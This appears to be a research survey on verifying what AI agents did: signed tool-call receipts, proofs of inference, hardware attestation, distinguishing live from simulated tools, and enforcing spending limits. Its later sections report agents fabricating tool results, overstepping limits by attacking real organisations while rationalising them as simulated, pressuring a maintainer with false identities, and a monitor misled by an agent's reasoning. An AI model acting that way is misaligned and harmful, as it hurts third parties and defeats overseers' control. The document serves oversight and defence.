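On 250 prepared cases, Epistemic Guard was right 93.2% of the time. On 60 answers from two models using live tool servers, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 supported or harmless answers. Maxwell's reported rates imply that without the receipts, the system would still have caught 25 unsupported claims, but with 24 false alarms. The receipts therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms, since a program without them has to treat every sentence like "I sent the email" as suspect.

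Seven of the 13 false alarms came from answers of the form "attempted X, but failed". Overseers want to encourage such honest admissions, but Epistemic Guard can prompt the model to try again when it flags an answer, so a careless setup could pressure an agent into removing a true report of failure. The other six false alarms came from tool names that the program didn't recognise, such as `execute_sql`.

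Mistral-NeMo-12B, a general-purpose model, did slightly better than Epistemic Guard on the live cases when given a list of the executed calls, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The general-purpose model's reported scores imply that it caught all 26 unsupported claims and raised 12 false alarms. Epistemic Guard was about eight times faster and didn't need a graphics processor. Its accuracy in ordinary use is still unclear, because the live sample is small and Maxwell, who built it, also labelled or audited most of the prepared cases.

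Receipts can be used to check more than whether an action took place. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a system that links each claim in an answer to an exact passage in a source, the version of that source, and the steps the agent took before making the claim. For the claim that the Harlow invoice was due on 8 October, the record would contain the passage from the email that gives the date. This is useful for paraphrases, which Basu acknowledges NabaOS can't always check.

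*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) combines receipts with a check on whether the agent was allowed to act. The operator writes a specification of permitted and prohibited actions. A separate local service signs a receipt for each tool call, and small "audit agents" compare the receipts with the specification. If an action looks wrong, the system prompts the agent for an explanation and can pause the agent or block its tools. In the invoice run, with a rule against unapproved payments over €400, the audit agents would flag the Harlow payment even though its receipt was valid.

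Gupta's evidence for this design is weak because the paper's text and table give different results for its 150 test episodes. According to the text, the system detected problems 12.4% sooner than ordinary log monitoring, but the times in the table, 11.9 and 21.8 seconds, imply 45%. The false alarm rate is under 7% in the text and 9% in the table. Gupta also states that an agent can't act undetected because every valid tool call passes through the signing layer. NabaOS relies on the same assumption about tool calls.

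### Who holds the key

A receipt is only as independent as the person or program that signs it. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) criticises NabaOS because the operator controls the harness that holds the signing key, so a dishonest operator could sign a receipt for a call that never happened. Epistemic Guard keeps the key from the agent but not from the operator, who runs the proxy. The agent may also reach the key if it is in a file on the same computer, so Maxwell recommends running the proxy under a separate user account or in a container.

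In Figuera's alternative, Sello, the called service signs the receipt. When the agent pays Harlow Print, the payment company would sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the shop owner could read it, and publish it in a public append-only log. The owner would find it using a reference derived from the authorisation the agent presented. She could then learn what the payment company had received without trusting the agent or the bookkeeping company.

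Services have to choose to take part, and Figuera concedes that none currently has a reason to. If the mail provider doesn't issue receipts, no one can tell from a missing receipt whether the agent forwarded an invoice to a stranger. A service could also cooperate with the operator to sign a false record.

*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (2026), by an author using the name xkumakichi, proposes that an agent sign a record of each tool call. The record includes the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, whether the call succeeded, and the time. The party that gave the agent the task can also sign the record. XAIP is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is an individual proposal that the task force has not adopted as a standard. The current version,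 dated 2 July 2026, expires on 3 January 2027.

xkumakichi's first version, from May 2026, stated that with both signatures neither party could fabricate the record alone. A revision in June withdrew the claim. The current version says only that two valid signatures tie both parties to the same record, since the second party might sign without checking anything, or the two might invent a call together. If the same company controls both keys, the second signature adds almost nothing.

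| Who holds the key | Example | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | XAIP with one signature | Later changes by people who store or forward the receipt | A false receipt from the agent program |
| Harness | NabaOS, ZeroClaw | A model that invents a receipt | A faulty harness or a dishonest operator |
| Separate program run by the operator | Epistemic Guard, Verifiability-First | Forgery by the agent's own code | A dishonest operator |
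| Called service | Sello | Forgery by the agent or the operator | A service that lies or issues no receipt |

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of the four model providers it examined, Anthropic and Google, sign data connected with a model's tool calls. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. These signatures let the provider confirm that nobody has altered the conversation, but outsiders can't use them to verify where a call came from. They also cover only the model's request to use a tool, not whether the tool ran, so most of the invented results that Gurram traced could have come with a signed request.

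### Old receipts and old keys

In a *replay*, an agent or an attacker presents a genuine receipt as evidence for a different action. Suppose the shop paid Harlow Print in September. In October, the agent could cite the September receipt for a payment it never made. The signature would still be valid because the September call was real.

To catch a reused receipt, a checker has to compare the payment number, time and run as well as the signature. Epistemic Guard can include a session identifier in each receipt, and its log checker rejects duplicate call identifiers and receipts from another session. ZeroClaw uses one key for every conversation until it restarts, so a checker can't tell from the key alone which conversation a receipt came from. xkumakichi advises rejecting duplicates and receipts outside a chosen time window. But XAIP receipts contain no one-time identifier, so two calls with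 identical details in the same millisecond would produce the same receipt.

An agent can also replay a receipt within one run, for example by looking up the account balance, making a payment and then citing the earlier lookup as its check. The receipt is genuine and recent, so the checker also has to verify the order of the calls.

The times on receipts may be wrong, because the signer usually supplies them. Someone who steals a key can sign a new receipt and date it before the theft. Sello addresses this by checking whether a withdrawn key was still valid when the public log accepted the receipt.

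Replacing signing keys regularly limits the damage if one is stolen, but it can make genuine receipts unverifiable. XAIP verifiers look up the signer's current keys. If an auditor checks an October receipt a year later and the operator has since removed the key that signed it, the check will fail unless somebody kept the old public key.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of the model's output

Receipts depend on an honest signer. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this dependence by giving mathematical evidence that someone performed a calculation correctly, without revealing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews these proofs for language models, where they mostly concern *inference*, the calculation that turns the model's input into its output.

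The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The commitment is a short code, similar to a hash, that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each answer, the provider expresses the calculation as a large set of equations and proves that it knows values satisfying them all. The customer can check the proof in seconds or less. A valid proof shows that the committed model produced this output from this input, so the check would expose a provider that secretly used a cheaper model.

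Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test in which the system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to verify the proof. The paper also proposes a method that takes milliseconds but replaces the cryptographic guarantee with weaker assumptions.

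Some published estimates are far higher. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments. The calculation multiplies the time for one zkLLM proof by 2,000. But according to Xia and colleagues, one such proof covers a pass over 2,048 tokens, and newer systems prove a whole generated answer at once.

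Proofs have also become faster to generate. *Sable* (2026) reports 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for zkLLM, and 0.56 for a newer system, FlashProve, counting only the parameters active for each token. Part of the difference comes from faster hardware. At FlashProve's rate, the 3,120 tokens of the invoice conversation would take roughly 35 seconds to prove for a model with 20 billion active parameters. That is still too slow for a chat, but acceptable for an audit or a large payment. Basu's argument that proofs take minutes per query is therefore becoming weaker.

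Basu also argues that proofs of inference address a different question, an objection that doesn't depend on speed. If a model invents the sentence "I searched the mailbox", a proof can show that the model generated it. The results of real tool calls are inputs to the calculation, so the proof doesn't verify them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a system for commercial model services and explicitly excludes the truth of outside tools' outputs from its guarantees.

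Song's system reduces the work by checking only random samples of the calculation, so with its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in an answer and still pass. The sampling is enough to catch a provider that routes a whole request to a cheaper model, but not one that changes the payee in a single tool call.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that the computer's owner can't easily inspect or alter. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing an *attestation*. Anyone who knows the hash of the approved program can check that the protected area was running it.

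Attestation could strengthen receipts for a shop owner who distrusts the agent's operator. If the harness and its signing key were inside the protected area, and the harness's code were public, she could check that the program issuing her receipts was the published one. This would make it much harder for the operator to sign a receipt for a call that never took place. The published code could still have bugs, and tools outside the protected area could still return false results.

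Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, as Xia and colleagues note, but it requires trust in the hardware. Song says this means trusting the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to *side-channel attacks*, which extract secrets from signs such as timing or power use. A model provider also needs particular graphics processors to use attestation, and Song says the method doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

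| Evidence | What it shows | Cost | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt from the harness | The harness recorded this call and result | Milliseconds | The operator |
| Receipt from the called service | The service recorded this request and answer | Little computing, but the service has to take part | The service |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | A particular model produced this output from this input | From seconds to many minutes of computing | The cryptography and the proof software |
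| Hardware attestation | A protected area was running a particular program | Little extra time, but special hardware | The chip's manufacturer and the chip's security |

A receipt from the called service is the most direct of these proofs that a tool ran. A harness receipt is the most practical, because an operator can add it without anyone else's cooperation. It is enough if the concern is an unreliable model rather than a dishonest operator.

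### What a valid receipt leaves open

A receipt shows that a signer recorded an exchange, but not that the tool's answer was true. Maxwell notes that a faulty or malicious server can report success for an action that failed, and the proxy will sign a valid receipt for the false answer. In Basu's test, 1.3% of the claims that NabaOS rated "Fully Verified" were wrong, mostly because the tool's output contained an error.

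A receipt doesn't show that anyone authorised the action either. The receipt for the €420 payment would look the same if the owner had told the agent never to pay without asking. Gupta's specification could settle this only if the operator had written the rule down in advance.

A receipt also doesn't show that the action had a real effect. XAIP's success field, for example, records whether the call met the agent's own criterion for success. If the harness was connected to the payment service's test version, every signature could be valid, including one from the payment company, even though no money had left the account.

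## Telling real tools from simulated ones

Developers have good reasons to connect agents to simulated services, and they often try to make the replies look real. A user who mistakes a simulated service for the real one may end up with an unpaid bill, but treating a real system as a simulation can do more damage. In 2026, agents in security tests acted against real organisations while describing them as part of an exercise.

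### From live service to invented reply

The agent's request to pay Harlow Print could go to any of five kinds of tool.

| Kind of tool | What happens to the €420 order | Why developers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Live service | The money moves | The task needs a real effect |
| Test account | The payment company's own software processes the order, but no money moves | To check that the harness and the service work together |
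| Dry run | The tool checks the order, reports what it would do and stops | To let a person preview the action |
| Scripted mock | A small program returns a reply that its author prepared | To run cheap tests that give the same result each time |
| Language-model simulator | A second language model writes a plausible reply | To avoid programming every tool by hand |

An elaborate scripted mock may keep a small database, so that a payment lowers a simulated balance and a later lookup returns the lower figure.

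ToolEmu (2023) was an early system that used a language model to simulate tools, which let researchers look for risky behaviour by agents without building each tool or exposing anyone to the consequences. Later systems extended the idea. *SynthTools* (2025) gives the simulating model a description of the tool and a note of the current state, and has it return an error for a faulty call and a consistent reply for a correct one. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) has a model write the tasks, simulate both the user and the tools, and evaluate the result.

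Much of this work serves training, in which an agent may make a huge number of calls. *ParaAgent* (2026) rejects live services for training because of their cost, instability and privacy risks. Its simulator learned from 241,949 real request-reply pairs and reuses stored replies where it can. An agent trained this way may therefore receive a real stored reply to one call and an invented reply to the next.

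According to *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026), language models that simulate tools tend to return made-up facts and fail to reflect earlier changes, while simulators written as ordinary code are consistent but take a lot of engineering. Live services are the most faithful, but the easily available ones often only let an agent read information.

Simulating an agent's tools can make judgements of its success only slightly less accurate. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures with both. Error messages are a harder test of a simulator, because real services return specific codes and formats. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared its simulated tools with the real ones of Lark, a workplace app, on 50 recorded interactions,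 half of which were failures. Replies from its code-based simulator were about three times as similar to the real ones as replies from a simpler simulator that returned generic errors.

### Simulated tools and fabricated calls

If the harness sends a payment order to a mock service, a call still takes place, and the log of executed calls records a request and a reply just as it would for a live service. Checking the log can therefore reveal calls the agent fabricated, which have no entry, but not whether the service was simulated.

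Simulated tools and fabricated results also need different remedies. An operator who finds a mock tool in a live product has to correct the harness's settings, because retraining the model to report honestly wouldn't help. Connecting real tools doesn't necessarily stop fabrication either, since Gurram found similar rates with real and simulated tools in a pilot.

When a language model simulates a tool, the data it invents is easy to confuse with data fabricated by the agent. For example, the simulator may invent a balance of €3,000, which the agent then reports correctly.

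### What the user, the overseer and the agent need to know

The shop owner wants to know whether Harlow Print got its money, and she can find out from her bank or the printer.

An overseer who runs a test usually knows that the tools are simulated, but may not know whether the agent would behave the same way with real ones. An agent that recognises the simulation may behave differently, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can distort a test. An agent that thinks its targets are simulated may feel free to do things it would not do to real people, which makes the test overstate the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because an agent that realises someone is testing its conduct may behave unusually well.

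There is some evidence that suspecting a test can make a model either more or less cautious. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models in conversation and in simulated robot control, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and in one episode the model wrote that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour but then went ahead. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes GLM 5.2 becoming more willing to try solutions outside its permitted scope after it decided its task was artificial.

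Some models already often recognize that their tools are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulated security exercises. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other six models did so in under 10%.

Careless details can reveal a simulation. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated habitat with a crew. The agents noticed placeholder names and sensor clocks that had started from zero. After the researchers corrected such details, the words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in the reports of only three of 672 episodes, and the agent didn't claim to be in a simulation in any of the three. The researchers caution that the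 corrections changed what the agents wrote but don't guarantee that the agents believed the habitat was real.

Another remedy is to change less of the agent's surroundings. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tests a model inside the harness it would use in deployment. It also cites a study of Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to near zero with more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave. Realism may account for only part of that drop, but the result is a reason to be cautious about high rates of misbehavior in crude simulations.

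The agent may need to know whether an action will affect real people, but it is the least able of the three to find out, because everything it learns arrives as text through the harness.

### Why the replies can't settle it

If a simulator returns every reply that the live service would have returned, with the same wording, delays and errors, no test that uses only those replies can distinguish the simulator from the service.

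Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(live | replies) / P(simulated | replies) = [P(replies | live) / P(replies | simulated)] × [P(live) / P(simulated)]

The last factor is the odds before anyone has seen a reply. If the owner is 95% sure that her payment service is live, these odds are 19 to 1. If the simulator is perfect, each reply is equally likely from the simulator and the live service, so the middle factor is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1 however many replies arrive. If a reply contains a detail ten times as likely from a simulator, such as a clock that starts from zero, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, or about a 66% chance that the service is live.

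No simulator is perfect, so a flaw can reveal that a tool is simulated. But finding no flaws may only mean that the simulator is good or that nobody tried a query that would reveal one.

A cryptographic check gives an agent weaker evidence that a website is real than it gives a human user. A real website can prove its identity with a private key, and a simulator without the key can't produce the proof, so a user who checks the proof on her own computer has strong evidence. An agent reads the result of the check through its harness, and a simulated harness can return "ok" whether or not the proof is valid. In one of AISI's exercises, Claude Opus 5 raised this possibility about a certificate check it had just made.

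Evidence that a tool is real has to come through a channel the simulator doesn't control. Which channels qualify depends on who might be running the simulation. For example, the owner's banking app is independent of a misconfigured harness, but a second tool supplied by the same harness isn't.

### Four checks through another channel

*Reading back the state* means looking at the outside system after the action. If the owner's banking app shows that €420 has left her account, she can rule out a test account, a dry run and a mock. Querying the payment tool for the status gives much weaker evidence, because a mock with a database can also return "completed". A real payment may not appear until the next day, so checking too early can mislead her.

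*A fresh random value* ties the change to this request. The owner could generate a random eight-digit code, ask the agent to include it in the payment reference, and look for it on her bank statement. A stranger would have a one in 100 million chance of guessing the code. Finding it on the statement rules out an old payment to Harlow Print and an unrelated one for the same amount. Finding it only in the tool's reply proves nothing, because a simulator would have received the code with the request and could copy it.

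*A counterparty's confirmation* comes from the person or company on the other side. If the owner calls Harlow Print on a telephone number she already had and the bookkeeper says that €420 arrived, she can rule out every kind of simulation, as well as a payment to the wrong supplier. An email in a mailbox the agent reads through the harness would be weaker evidence, since whoever simulated the payment could also have simulated the email. Confirmation alone doesn't show that the agent, rather than her business partner, made the payment, but the random code can. The main drawback is that the counterparty has to answer.

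*A computation challenge* suits tools that are supposed to calculate something. The owner's software company could make up a new sentence, ask a code interpreter for its SHA-256 hash, and compute the same hash on its own computer. A mock with prepared replies can't have the answer, and a language model pretending to be an interpreter would probably get it wrong. A correct hash shows that some program did the calculation, but not which computer ran it or whether that computer was connected to anything. A fake payment service could also pass, because computing a hash doesn't test whether the service can move money.

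A payment company could combine two of these ideas by signing the owner's random code with a key used only in its live service. The owner could then verify the signature on her own computer without waiting for a bank statement. The company would have to keep that key out of its test version, or the signature would no longer distinguish the live service from the test one.

### Tests that reached real organisations

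In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

Each exercise asked the model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation and stated that the model had no internet access. The machines were connected all along because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. The models reached different conclusions about what the real systems were.

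| Model | What it reached | What it took the target to be | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company that shared its name with the fictional target | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A public software registry and a security company | Part of a simulated internet | Argued that it was still in a simulation, and continued |
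| Internal research model (one run) | An unrelated company's systems | Part of the exercise | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |

Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. Early on, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would not be acceptable, but it then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was correct. When automated security scanners installed the package, their response should have been the best evidence that the internet was real, but the model took them for scripted actors.

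Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, saying the models had believed their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew the claim about the models' beliefs as too strong, because it had inferred those beliefs from what the models wrote. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model had tried to abandon its task after accidentally making the target unreachable, but the command for giving up didn't work.

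The evidence for the change of view came from experiments on the transcripts. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but rarely did so during the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

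The researchers then gave the model clearer evidence that the internet was real and let it continue. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model always gave up its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

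The internal research model tested whether its internet was real, and its attempt shows how unreliable such tests are from the inside. It found genuine security certificates, which suggested the internet was real. But when it repeated an earlier request, it got an error in 0.155 seconds and decided that no real connection could be that fast. It wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

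Knowing that the target was real was not enough to stop Opus 4.7. In replays, it acted against the company in about 69% of runs, and in about 67% when Anthropic added a record showing a business registered years earlier. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and in most of those runs the model viewed things without changing them. An explicit note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Because the model assumed it had permission, even a perfect test of whether the target was real would not have protected this company.

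### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July 2026, while comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks and defence). It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

This time AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the model providers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do, and it had not told the agents to leave outside systems alone. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving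 the test systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions, but found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that. AISI's explanation also includes faulty prompts that, in some runs, made the task look impossible within its intended limits. But some agents overstepped those limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

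AISI initially reported a "mixed picture" of whether the agents had understood that they were acting on the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues then recreated the situation with simulated tools. In long runs, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task without being asked, it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after the researchers added a section telling it not to.

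Many of its reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were poor. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and whenever the models gave one, it supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers suspect that the goal of finishing the task shaped the models' reasoning. Their evidence is largely what the models wrote about themselves, and the follow-up took place in a simulation that the models might have recognised as one.

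Five of the other six models tested this way also often continued in situations where they said, when asked separately, that continuing would harm real people.

### Enforcing the label

An agent's belief that it is in a test is no safeguard. The belief can be wrong, as it apparently was for the internal research model, and Mythos 5 often continued regardless of what it said about its targets. In Anthropic's later simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively, and only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The same inference would be dangerous in a test that was accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage this inference, because many training environments are simulated.

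An overseer can't rely on another model to notice, by reading an agent's reasoning, that the agent has mistaken real tools for simulated ones. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the reasoning's repeated statements that everything was simulated as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

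Whoever runs a simulated test has to block every route to outside systems except those the test needs, and give the agent only credentials that work on test services, because saying "this is a simulation" in the prompt doesn't disconnect the agent from real systems. They also have to check the blocks from inside the environment before the run starts. Anthropic says that carefully validating internet access and monitoring the logs in real time could have prevented its incidents. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and now requires a reason for each decision to allow internet access.

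An isolated agent may look less capable than it is because it can't download ordinary tools. Limiting its access to a list of permitted addresses is a compromise, but each permitted service is another place where the agent could have a real effect.

The shop owner needs the same enforcement in the opposite direction. Her bookkeeping company can store the test and live payment keys separately, and set the harness not to start unless the key, the service's address and the intended mode match. The harness can then use its own settings to label each payment "test mode" or "live". The label shouldn't come from the agent's message, because the model may have received the same reply in either mode.

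## Setting and checking limits on resource use

Labelling a payment "live" doesn't stop an agent from making it ten times or running up a large bill for model use in the process. To prevent this, operators set *resource bounds*, which are limits on what an agent can use, enforced by software outside the model.

### Runaway costs

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 reports of agents that overspent, taken from the public issue trackers of 21 agent-building projects. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because a fault made the agent compact its conversation repeatedly. The largest loss in a single report was about $2,150. Khan searched for complaints about cost, so the reports show that overspending recurs across many projects but not how common it is.

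*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) repeats a more dramatic story, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The story is secondhand and the paper gives no records, so it is weaker evidence than the user reports that Khan quotes.

Loops cause many overruns, for example when an agent keeps retrying a call that fails. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that delegate a task to one subagent after another until they reach a depth limit or a timeout, and groups of agents that exhaust their resources by sending each other too many messages. Each step in such a loop can use few resources and look reasonable, so a limit on total use is more likely to catch the problem than a check of each step.

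### What an operator can limit

| Resource | Possible limit for the shop's agent | What can enforce it | When the amount is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50,000 per run | Harness or model provider | Mostly after each model call |
| Money | €500 in payments, €2 in model charges | Payment service or harness | Before a payment, but after a model call |
| Elapsed time | 10 minutes | Harness or operating system | At any moment |
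| Tool calls | 20, including at most 3 payments | Harness or proxy | Before each call |
| Parallel processes | 4 subagents | Harness or operating system | Before each one starts |
| Network reach | Only the mail and payment services | Firewall or proxy | Before each connection |

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal budgets, for an agent's own computation, from external budgets, for its actions. In the invoice case, the bookkeeping company pays for the computation and the shop owner pays the invoices, so the two limits on money protect different people. A €2 limit on model charges would not stop the agent from paying the €1,150 Brandt invoice a month early.

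A limit on one resource is often a poor substitute for a limit on another. Khan tested the step and turn limits of three popular agent frameworks against a spending cap of about half a cent. Spending reached as much as 1,395% of the cap because these limits count steps regardless of what each one costs.

### Instructions, running balances and enforced limits

An operator can write "use at most 20 tool calls" in the agent's prompt, but the model may miscount its calls or fail to follow the instruction. Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded tight token limits stated in the prompt.

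The harness can also show the agent how much of its limit remains, such as "14 of 20 calls left". The agent then doesn't have to count, but it still decides whether to stop.

If a limit of 20 calls is enforced, the harness refuses the 21st call whatever the model writes. Only an enforced limit is a resource bound, but it can be combined with telling the agent about the limit and letting it check how much remains. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) does all three. Its task instructions tell the agent that it has limited time and a limited budget for model calls, give it two tools for looking up the balances, and warn that the harness will stop the run when either runs out.

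A log entry showing that the harness refused a call is better evidence that a limit was in force than a low bill, since the run may have been cheap anyway. If there is no such entry, the operator can set a very low limit in test mode and check that the next call fails. The operator also has to prevent the agent from editing the harness's configuration, because the agent could otherwise raise its own limit. Khan notes that software on the customer's side can't bypass a cap that the model provider enforces on its own servers. But such caps usually cover a whole account, so they can't give each agent its own budget.

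### Reserving money before a call

Suppose an agent has $10 left and starts five calls at once, each costing $3. If the harness checks the balance before each call and records the cost afterwards, all five checks show $10 available, so all five calls go ahead and the agent spends $15.

The harness can prevent this by reserving the money before each call starts. The first call reserves $3 and leaves $7, the second leaves $4, and the third leaves $1. The harness refuses the other two, so the agent spends $9. In general, the harness should allow a call only if

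money spent + money reserved + maximum cost of the new call ≤ budget.

The harness has to check the balance and reserve the amount for a call in a single step. Otherwise, two calls could both read the balance before either reduces it. When a call finishes, the harness replaces the reservation with the amount the call used and releases the rest.

Khan tested a shared spending cap with three subagents that each made one model call at the same time. Each call cost 23 units (thousandths of a cent), and the cap was 60. When the program checked the balance first and recorded the cost later, the subagents spent 69 units in each of the 30 trials. When it reserved 31 units for each call, spending never exceeded the cap. The trials were nearly identical repeats, so they show how the fault works but not how often it happens in practice.

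A cautious reservation can block work that would have fit within the limit. Two of Khan's calls would have used only 46 units, but the program had to reserve 62 for them, so it allowed only one. Khan's default estimation method reserved about four to six times what calls actually used. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, brought the reservation close to actual use but added about one to two seconds per call.

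### Dividing a budget among subagents

If a parent agent has $10 and gives four subagents $4 each, it has authorised $16 of spending. The group can then overspend by $6 even if each subagent stays within its own limit. The harness therefore has to subtract each subagent's budget from the parent's balance when it assigns that budget. After two subagents have received $4 each, only $2 remains for the other two.

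Ye and Tan propose a conservation law under which the subagents' budgets must add up to no more than what remains of the parent's budget. They also suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs. With a 10% reserve, a parent with $10 left could give four subagents $2.25 each.

Ye and Tan tested the rule on a chain of three research agents, using 50 topics, and the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total. In one run, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Dividing the budget correctly therefore doesn't prevent overruns if the harness detects them only after the call.

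The harness can also count the same money twice when separate branches of the work rejoin. If two subagents each pass a third a reference to the same $2, the third has $2 to spend, not $4. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) covers this case in its rules for shared budgets.

### Payments with an unknown outcome

Zhu and Wang also show how a refund can cause overspending. Suppose the shop owner authorises two payments, and the harness assigns one each to subagents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment order, but the reply gets lost. After a timeout, the harness treats A's payment as failed and returns A's allowance to the shared budget. B uses that allowance for another payment. A's payment then completes, so three payments go out instead of two.

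Zhu and Wang propose keeping A's allowance reserved until the payment service reliably confirms whether the payment happened. A timeout doesn't count as confirmation, so if no answer ever comes, the allowance stays locked and the agent may have to leave other work undone. They prove that this method keeps spending within the budget, assuming every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rules. They tested it with simulated crashes and lost messages, not in a live business.

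### Counting tokens

The harness can count tool calls and subagents before each one starts, but it usually relies on the model provider for token counts, which tend to arrive after the model call. *GateTruth* (2026), which tests agents on chip-design tasks, checks its limits only between calls, so one long call can exceed the budget before the next check.

An operator can limit the overshoot by capping the length of each answer. Suppose a provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A call with 3,000 input tokens and a cap of 2,000 output tokens should cost at most $0.009 + $0.030 = $0.039, so the harness should reserve that amount.

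According to Khan, this calculation fails for some reasoning models because their providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output cap doesn't cover. For those models, the operator has to limit reasoning through the provider's separate settings. The harness may also undercount tokens if it cancels an answer partway, because the message with the final token count may never arrive.

### Checking the provider's bill

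An operator can use its own log to check how many model calls it made, but a bill with the right number of calls can still be wrong. If one call cost $0.10 and another $0.02, a bill that lists the first twice and omits the second charges $0.20 instead of $0.12. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a system that addresses such errors when a broker sits between the customer and the model provider. TokenProv uses signed receipts from the provider to check that the bill covers the right calls and charges for the right number of tokens. It adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request.

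A signed receipt can still contain a false count. Even when users can see the whole answer, they can't verify the number of tokens from it, because the same text can be split in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. The user receives the same word either way and can't prove which split the model produced.

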